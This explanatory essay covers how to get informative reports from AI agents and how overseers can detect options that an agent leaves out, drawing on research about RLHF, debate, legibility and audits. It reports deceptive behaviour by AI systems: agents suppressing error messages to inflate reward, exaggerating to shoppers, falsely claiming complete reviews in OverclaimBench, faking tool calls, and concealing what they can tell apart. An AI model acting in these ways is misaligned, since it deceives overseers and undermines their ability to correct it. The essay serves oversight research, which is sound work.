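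Suppose the trained agent has a higher apparent value than the best available agent but a lower true value. By the equation, this is possible only if its overestimate is larger or its underestimate is smaller than the best agent's. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and an agent can show both.

Deceptive inflation is the more familiar of the two. In the paper's example, an agent has to install graphics software and can add a short command that hides error messages. The evaluator sees a log without errors and can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the agent never attempted it. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, the agent gets more reward for hiding errors than for leaving them visible, so it learns to hide them.

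An overjustifying agent wastes effort proving how well it has done. Suppose a careful repair is worth 10 but looks worth only 6, because its safety checks leave no trace in the log. A slower repair that documents every check is worth 8 and looks worth 8. RLHF trains the agent to choose the slower repair, even though no one has been deceived. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

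To avoid both failures, an overseer has to match their scepticism to how often the agent's omissions actually hide something, and that rate changes as the agent learns. A trusting overseer rewards the agent for leaving out option D, while one who distrusts every short report rewards it for attaching forty pages of logs or choosing the repair that is easiest to document.

Developers could try to correct for what evaluators can't see. If they knew exactly what evaluators believed after reading each log, they could sometimes work out what the evaluators wanted. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, and the corrected version found it in three, once by what Lang and colleagues consider luck. But some information is missing from the feedback. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so no number of comparisons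 between logs can show how much people would object to the hiding.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Evaluators can judge advice better after seeing its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from *Machine Bullshit*, applied this idea to a shopping assistant. The assistant can see the features and prices of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who rates the conversation as soon as it ends is rating how good they expect the product to be, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

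Their method delays the rating:

1. The assistant answers the customer's questions.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A simulation reveals the consequences, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
4. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the consequences says which of two conversations was better.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of conversation more likely.

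The simulation doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence about the product, so exaggeration can't improve the simulated outcome. This holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the assistant can't influence its errors. In most of the training, a larger language model played the customer and the evaluator and ran the simulation, so nobody faced real consequences.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants and scored each outcome by how well it served the customer. A product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

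| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers could not tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. Those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. This result fits the rise in paltering that *Machine Bullshit* found after training for user satisfaction.

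The weakness for an overseer is that the outcome shows only how the chosen option turned out. In this experiment, buyers learned whether their purchase met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper product would have met it too. The database overseer would likewise learn nothing about D from seeing the shop back online. Liang and colleagues also trained assistants with "oracle hindsight", which gives the evaluator full information about the options, and this aligned satisfaction with true value. An equivalent for the database would need a simulation of every option, including the ones the agent left out. That is easy for three products, each with eight features and a price, but an outage can have consequences for weeks, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

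### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach trains the agent to write so that mistakes are easy to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) called this legibility and studied it with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As this training went on, contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

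The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round of the game has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds and the known answers.
2. The prover trains against the new verifier. In its helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convince it.

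With each round, the verifier becomes harder to fool because it has been trained on more of the sneaky prover's misleading solutions. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that incorrect ones can't easily imitate. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover, which Kirchner and colleagues call completeness, and rejects every incorrect solution from any comparable prover, which they call soundness.

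Although no people took part in the training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over the rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, but that evidence comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

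The method lowers accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60 percent of problems, compared with about 80 percent for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee instead train a solver only to get the right answer, then train a second model, the translator, to keep the solver's answer but rewrite its solution in a form the verifier can check. With small models, the translated solutions were correct 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver's own. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3 percent, though they note that this may be partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

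Separating the two jobs also closes the loophole in the decision reward, since the translator can't change the proposal. But it makes the report less closely connected to the decision. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, so a translator can meet this definition without keeping the solver's reasons. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reasoned. In mathematics a sound proof is enough, however the model found the answer. But an overseer who wants to know why the agent avoided calling the engineer would get a good argument for the standby copy, written by a model that didn't make the choice.

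The size of the verifier also matters. Training worked when the verifier had itself been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the two models were equally large, the verifier stopped becoming more robust and the solutions were hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. If the pattern is real, there may be a limit to how much larger an agent can be than its verifier before this method fails.

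### Rewarding the reader's accuracy

The most direct way to get informative reports is to reward the agent when a person who reads the report decides correctly. Asking a person about every draft would be too slow, so Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to predict what people would decide. The people judged whether a short social media post came from a person or an AI. Each explanation listed hints, such as "look for" a certain kind of phrase, and never gave a verdict.

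They collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers who had read hints by three leading language models. These people were right only 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Shu and colleagues then trained a set of small neural networks to predict, from a post and its hints, how likely a person was to answer "AI". For new posts, the predictor gives the probability *q* that a reader of the hints would answer correctly, and the language model writing the hints receives

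reward = 1 + log *q*, but never less than −5

Hints score about 0.9 if they give readers a 90 percent chance of being right, 0.3 if the chance is 50 percent, and −1.3 if it is 10 percent. Because the reward is logarithmic, badly misleading hints lose more than excellent ones gain. The model writes eight sets of hints for each post. Training favours the sets that score above the group's average, with small penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model.

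In the final experiment, 693 people judged new posts with hints from one of four models, which differed only in what their training rewarded. The percentages are adjusted for differences between people and between posts.

| What the training rewarded | Readers' accuracy | On posts by people | On posts by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy of human readers | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Predicted accuracy of a language model playing a human reader | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
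| The correctness of the model's own verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| The preference of a language-model judge | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The third row shows most clearly why the reward matters. That model's verdicts were right 85.7 percent of the time in testing, but its hints conveyed little of that knowledge to readers. Training on preferences, the closest of the four to an approval reward, had the worst results.

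Still, 63.7 percent is modest, and people would have done much better by accepting the third model's verdicts. The hints may also work partly by implying a verdict. Shu and colleagues give the example of a post whose author is "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI wrote it, and a hint about "informal emotive language" suggests a person did, although both refer to the same words. Among the original volunteers, accuracy on AI posts was 65.3 percent when the hints sounded like descriptions of AI writing and 37.3 percent when they sounded like descriptions of human writing.

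When the agent is right, a reader who understands the evidence and one who has only picked up the agent's opinion both earn full reward for a correct decision. When the agent is wrong, the reader who understands the evidence can still notice. Developers could test for this understanding by deliberately giving the report writer wrong proposals and counting how many of them readers refuse. In the example of the 100 proposals, the informative reports' advantage comes from the 24 wrong proposals that overseers refuse.

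### Where nobody knows the right decision

Each of these methods requires someone to know the right answer during training. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, Shu and colleagues knew who had written each post, and Liang and colleagues had a table of every product's features. Developers could train a database agent on simulated outages whose best repair they already know. But people most want help from capable agents on problems that nobody has solved yet, and developers can't use the decision reward there because they have no right answer to compare with the overseer's decision. They may be tempted to use the approval reward instead, since it doesn't require one.

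An incomplete key can be worse than none. In the earlier example of 100 trial overseers, 90 approved A after reading a report that compared it only with B, and 35 approved it when the report also mentioned D. If the key lists D as the best option, refusing A is correct, and the average reward is 0.65 for the report that mentions D and 0.10 for the one that omits it. If whoever wrote the key considered only A, B and C, approving A is correct, and the average rewards are 0.35 and 0.90. Training for correct decisions would then teach the agent to hide D, the option that the key's writer overlooked.

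Developers therefore have to hope that good behavior learned on checkable cases will carry over to the rest. Liang and colleagues found some evidence that it can. They trained a model only on shopping conversations, then gave it standard tests of other kinds of honesty. On one group of tests for made-up information, its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings. The model also became slightly less inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. But these tests also have known answers, and they measure what a model says about facts, not whether it tells an overseer about a better plan.

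Training reward also can't distinguish an agent that has learned to be candid from one that is candid only when someone is likely to have the answer. Both would write the same reports on simulated outages and differ only on real ones, or on problems too hard to have an answer key. A reasonable test would train the agent on outages for which a program can calculate the best repair, then examine its reports on outages that took a panel of engineers a week to settle. A large drop in overseers' accuracy would be a clear warning. A small drop would be reassuring about problems that engineers can solve in a week, but less so about problems they can't solve at all.

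### Stand-ins for human readers

Most of these methods also replace the human reader with a model during training, because people are slow and expensive. The results are mixed. Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier was a useful guide to what people could check, but Shu and colleagues' language model imitated people poorly. Asked to judge posts as a human reader would, it was right 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for people given the same kind of hints. It presumably recognised AI writing without the hints, so its answers revealed little about which hints help people who don't recognise it.

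The predictor that Shu and colleagues trained on real judgments was much better. It correctly predicted 71.0 percent of individual decisions on posts it had not seen, close to the 72.9 percent they estimate is the maximum possible without knowing who was answering. Its accuracy was 60.8 percent without the hints, so it had learned something about how hints affect people. The training data came from thousands of volunteers doing a task that needs no expertise, but a company could not easily collect 21,000 decisions about database failures from qualified overseers.

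A stand-in that predicts people well can also stop doing so once an agent trains against it. Wen and colleagues' two simple tests correlated with evaluators' judgments of programs nearly as well as evaluators' judgments correlated with each other (.59 and .63). The tests were still a bad training target because a program can pass both and fail most of the others. Developers should therefore keep showing the agent's latest reports to real overseers and retrain the stand-in on their decisions.

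For reports that may leave out an option, the stand-in must also lack the same information as the overseer. A model that can work out option D from the logs will reject A whether or not the report mentions D, so the agent gets no extra reward for mentioning it. The human overseer, who can't work out D, then gets a report that was adequate only for a reader who could.

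## Checking a report for missing alternatives

Training can't guarantee that an agent will mention the option its overseer would have preferred, so someone has to check. The overseer needs a second list of options from another source, because rereading the report won't reveal an option it leaves out. The overseer also needs a way to ask the agent about differences between the two lists.

### A procedure in five steps

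1. Before reading the report, write down what would count as a serious alternative.
2. Get a list of options from a person, document or program that hasn't seen the report.
3. Compare that list with the options in the report.
4. Ask the agent about each serious option that its report left out.
5. Record the question, the answer and the decision.

For the failing database, the overseer might count an option as serious if someone could start it within ten minutes and it would cost less than $50,000. The overseer should set this standard before reading the report. An overseer who has just read that A saved $370,000 compared with restoring the backup may see the decision as a choice between repairs. They might then set a standard that excludes D, because pausing orders and asking the engineer isn't a repair.

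For the second list, the company could give another agent the alert, the written outage procedure and the records of earlier failures, but not the report. If the records include a similar failure in March, when the agent paused orders and called the engineer, the other agent should list D along with A and C. Both agents can work at the same time, so the check adds little time to the outage.

| Option | In the report? | On the second list? | Serious? | Ask the agent? |
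|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, switch to the standby copy (30) | Yes, chosen | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, restore the backup (400) | Yes, as the foil | No | No | No |
| C, repair in place (60) | No | Yes | No | No |
| D, pause orders and ask the engineer (20) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The report omits D, the only serious alternative, and lists only one that turns out not to be serious. The overseer asks the agent whether it considered D, what D would cost and why it proposed A instead. The overseer has to ask because they can't treat the omission as an admission without knowing which options the agent had found.

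If the agent replies that it rejected D because the manager wanted the shop to stay open, the overseer can decide whether that was worth 10 thousand dollars. They can also test the stated reason later by rerunning the decision without it. If the agent replies that nobody could reach the engineer, the overseer can check by phoning the engineer. If it never considered D, the overseer can still choose D. After several outages, the company can also use the written record to look for repeated omissions. Leaving D out of one report might be an accident, but failing to mention calling a human in 14 of 20 outages is a pattern.

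The cost limit could exclude a good option. In the earlier case of the rare fault that would ruin the standby copy, C was a better choice than A, which had an expected cost of $146,000, but this standard excludes C. An overseer who doubts the agent's estimates should set a looser limit and accept a longer list of questions.

### Independent lists

Two lists also give an estimate of how many options are on neither. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, called capture-recapture. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose an agent lists 10 options and an independent source lists 8, with 5 in common. The source found half of the agent's options. If it also found half of all the options there are, then its 8 are half of the total, which is

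10 × 8 / 5 = 16

The two lists together contain 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 different options, so about three remain unseen.

The estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. With four options in common it would be 20, and with six it would be about 13. It is useless for very short lists. In the database example, the report mentions two options and the second list has three, with one in common. This gives an estimate of six, when there are only four. The method also counts every option equally, so it can't show whether the unseen ones are any good.

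Its main weakness is that it gives too low an estimate when some options are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 20 options, and each source has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the ten obvious ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the ten obscure ones. On average, each source lists 10 options, and 8.2 of them appear on both lists. The estimate is then 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12, and the two lists together already contain nearly 12 different options. The overseer would conclude that almost nothing was missing, when about eight options were. Two agents with the same training are likely to produce this error.

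*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) supports choosing a source that differs from the agent. It models each observer by which situations it can tell apart, and proves that adding a monitor to a group improves the group's ability to tell situations apart only if it separates two situations that all the others confuse. The theorem doesn't cover thinking of options, but the same reasoning probably applies. For example, a second database specialist might list the same three repairs as the agent, while a customer service manager who knows nothing about databases might suggest closing the shop for an hour.

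Differences in wording cause the opposite error. One list may contain "pause orders" and the other "put the site in maintenance mode". If the person comparing the lists counts these as two options, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

### Planted alternatives

A company can measure how often its agent leaves out good options by planting some. In a simulated outage, the testers could add a cheap read-only mode for the shop to the written procedure, then count how many reports mention it. Because the testers already know the option exists, the check doesn't depend on anyone thinking of it.

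*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used this method with defects instead of options. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a large set of files and write a one-page brief. The agent checks 240 mathematical proofs in one task, plans two weeks of work for a software team from 519 documents in another, and reviews code in the other three. The researchers hid one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Before testing any agents, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and reported nothing after they repaired the defect.

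The researchers ran 12 models, most of them 20 times on each task. In the prompts, they asked the agents to describe what their review had covered and put no pressure on them to mislead anyone. They then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They gave an agent credit for a file if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects it missed |
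|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs, and 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate varied from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and claimed to have read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had read nothing from 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 admitted in one run that 113 unread proofs were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

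Agents reported a planted defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8 percent when they hadn't. These rates and the table imply that agents had not read all the evidence in about four fifths of the misses. If missing alternatives follow the same pattern, agents usually leave them out because they didn't look, and making an agent more candid about what it found would recover only a minority of them. Agents also missed some defects after reading the evidence. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof.

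More thorough reviewing helped agents report more defects but did not make them more honest about the remaining gaps. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents or forbade it. Delegation raised the share of defects reported from 49.9 to 69.6 percent and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. However, 93.8 percent of the incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 80.7 percent without delegation. Training models against false claims may not prevent misleading reviews either. OpenAI had reported reducing such claims in its o3 model by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but its later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

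The exact rates apply only to these five tasks, which the researchers deliberately made difficult. They designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. A language model decided whether each report was misleading, but its verdicts were consistent. When it judged every incomplete review eight times, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time.

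In the table, the reports in which agents admitted a gap missed more defects than any others. A score based only on misses would therefore penalise agents for telling readers where not to rely on their reports, so companies should score admitted gaps separately.

Planting options is harder than planting defects. A defect is in a particular file, but an agent may have to combine several facts to see that an option exists. If testers describe the option on its own page, it may be easier to find than D would be in a real outage, and the test will then overstate how well the agent finds options. An agent that recognises the test may also search more carefully than usual. Testers should use simulated outages, because an overseer in a real one might try to carry out an option that doesn't exist.

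### When the agent denies having seen an option

The false claims in OverclaimBench were easy to disprove because the record showed which files the agent had opened. An agent's claim to have seen less than it did is much harder to disprove. Mahran's October 2026 paper gives a mathematical reason for this difference.

Suppose an agent claims it can tell an up-to-date standby copy from one that is three days old. If it can't, it must respond to both in the same way, so a tester who presents both cases and knows that they need different responses will expose the false claim. Now suppose the agent can tell them apart but denies it. It can respond to both exactly as an agent that can't tell would, and no test of its behaviour will then distinguish the two agents.

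The proof assumes that the agent imitates the weaker one perfectly and carries no memory from one test to the next. A real agent might slip, but Mahran points out that a slip doesn't prove concealment, because any pattern of answers could also come from an honest agent with unusual weaknesses.

Mahran's argument suggests that the overseer should treat the agent's two possible answers differently, though applying it to missing options goes beyond what Mahran proved. If the agent claims to have considered D, the overseer can ask for details and compare them with the log. If the agent says it never saw D, further questions are unlikely to help, because an agent that did see D can answer them all as one that didn't would. Asking "What else did you miss?" is a weak test even of an honest agent, because, as Mahran proves, an agent's reports can't reveal a difference between two situations that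 look the same to it.

The overseer therefore needs evidence that the agent doesn't control. Mahran shows that if a model controls only one source and the evaluator checks that source against others, the model can hide only what all the others miss. For the database agent, the obvious second source is the log. If the log shows that the agent opened the page describing D, either its denial is false or it overlooked what it had read. The OverclaimBench results suggest that such oversights do happen, since agents failed to report about one in six of the defects whose evidence they had read. If the page isn't in the log, the agent may still have known about D, because a language model can learn from its training that people call engineers.

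The company must also make sure the agent can't alter the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Once the overseer knows about D, they can decide on the database without first finding out whether the agent hid D or missed it. The denial matters for how far to trust the agent next time, but a single denial is weak evidence. If the agent denied seeing 25 options over a year and the log shows it had opened pages describing 12 of them, the company has good reason to stop relying on its denials.

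### Auditing a sample of reports

Getting a second list for every report may cost too much, so a company might check only some reports. An auditor also has more time than an overseer during an outage. The engineer who wasn't called that night can write a list of options the next morning, as long as they haven't seen the report or heard how the repair turned out.

A small audit can create too much confidence. Suppose an auditor picks 30 reports at random and finds that none omits a serious alternative. If a share *p* of all reports omit one, the chance of finding no omissions in 30 reports is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is 9.5 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be about 10 percent. For an agent that writes 1,000 reports a year, that would be about 100 reports with a serious alternative missing. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a clean audit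 is 3 divided by the number of reports audited, so ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 clean reports.

This calculation assumes that the auditor notices every omission. If the auditor notices only half, the same 30 clean reports are consistent with an omission rate as high as about 19 percent. An auditor who works only from the agent's log will notice an even smaller share of omissions when the agent never considered the option, because those options don't appear in the log either.

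The result also applies only to the agent that wrote the reports, so the count should start again from zero after an update. The company should choose the sample after the agent has written its reports, so that the agent can't take more care over the ones it expects someone to check. Serious outages should make up a larger share of the audits than they do of all outages. If one outage in 50 is serious, a random sample of 30 has a 55 percent chance of containing none.

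### An opposing agent

The company could also have an opposing agent read the proposal and earn a reward for naming a better option that the first agent left out. If the first agent proposed A, the opponent could earn the reward by pointing to D.

The idea comes from debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue, and a person or weaker model judges. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an overseer deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

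Early results on debate were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates between people and 74 percent after hearing a single human adviser. With AI systems in those roles, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, which was not a significant difference. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate between language models helped judges who couldn't see the text under discussion, so part of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judges lacked. Kenton and others tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When no text was hidden from the judge, they found that debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. But when the AI could choose which answer to defend, as an agent with a proposal does, the judge accepted its choice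 less often in a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser.

A lone adviser can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Two later studies tested people who already had an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after hearing from a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, with about half of the people led to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not improve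 with a single adviser. People were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time after the debate, so an overseer shouldn't assume that adding an opponent will lead people to the right answer.

Using a language model as the judge is riskier. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a possible explanation, though it is tentative because they tested only five pairings of models. One model solved programming and logic problems, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from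 wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, which would suit an overseer with little time.

However, most of this evidence doesn't concern missing options. In the debates, the judge chose between answers it had already been given. Elasky and colleagues' critic assessed the proposed solution but didn't offer one of its own. A critic like that could approve the switch to the standby copy without mentioning D. The opponent needs to be rewarded for naming a better option, and none of these studies tested that.

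Rewarding the opponent whenever the overseer abandons the proposal gives it a reason to exaggerate the merits of whatever it names. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw a version of this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions in a separate role, with a weaker model as judge. The solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers when there was no critic. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. But in early trials the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain itself.

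A company could apply the same limit and reward the opponent only for options that someone later confirms were available and better. It should also let the opponent report that it found nothing, or the opponent will object to every proposal. Confirming that an option was better is difficult, though, because the company carries out only one option. The overseer may also be unable to resolve the argument at the time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater quickly produces an argument that its opponent can't refute efficiently. Newer debate rules avoid this for some kinds of problem.

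### Alternatives in US environmental review

Governments have long required people to report alternatives to what they propose. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement for certain projects they build, fund or approve. The statement must describe the project's significant effects and identify feasible alternatives.

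The process includes something like the second list, since outsiders can comment on a draft. In 2020, a group of counties in Utah applied to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil. The federal agency responsible published a draft statement, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. Unlike the source in the five-step procedure, these commenters could see the draft, so the agency's list may have shaped their suggestions. The final statement was more than 3,600 pages long, which few people could read in full.

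Agencies still have this legal duty, but courts now give them wide discretion in meeting it. Opponents of the railway argued that the statement should have covered the oil drilling and refining it would encourage in more detail. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). It described NEPA as purely procedural, meaning that an agency must report the effects and alternatives but may still choose the more harmful project. The Court also told judges to defer to an agency's choices about which alternatives to examine and how deeply, as long as those choices are broadly reasonable.

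The Council on Environmental Quality (2026) has also finalized its removal of the detailed national rules, which were all its regulations under the Act, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, effective 8 January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury says each agency's own procedures are now the main working rules and notes renewed interest in Congress in changing the Act.

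A company that copied this arrangement would let the agent decide which alternatives were feasible. The agent could then leave out D by treating any plan that pauses orders as infeasible. This is a good reason for the overseer to set the standard for feasibility before the agent reports.

The Supreme Court's approach to incomplete statements is a more useful model. A court need not overturn an approval because of a gap in the statement unless there is reason to believe the agency might have decided differently with the gap filled. A similar rule would save a company from reopening decisions over trivial omissions. But anyone challenging a decision would have to show that the missing option might have mattered, and an overseer who has never heard of option D can't do that.
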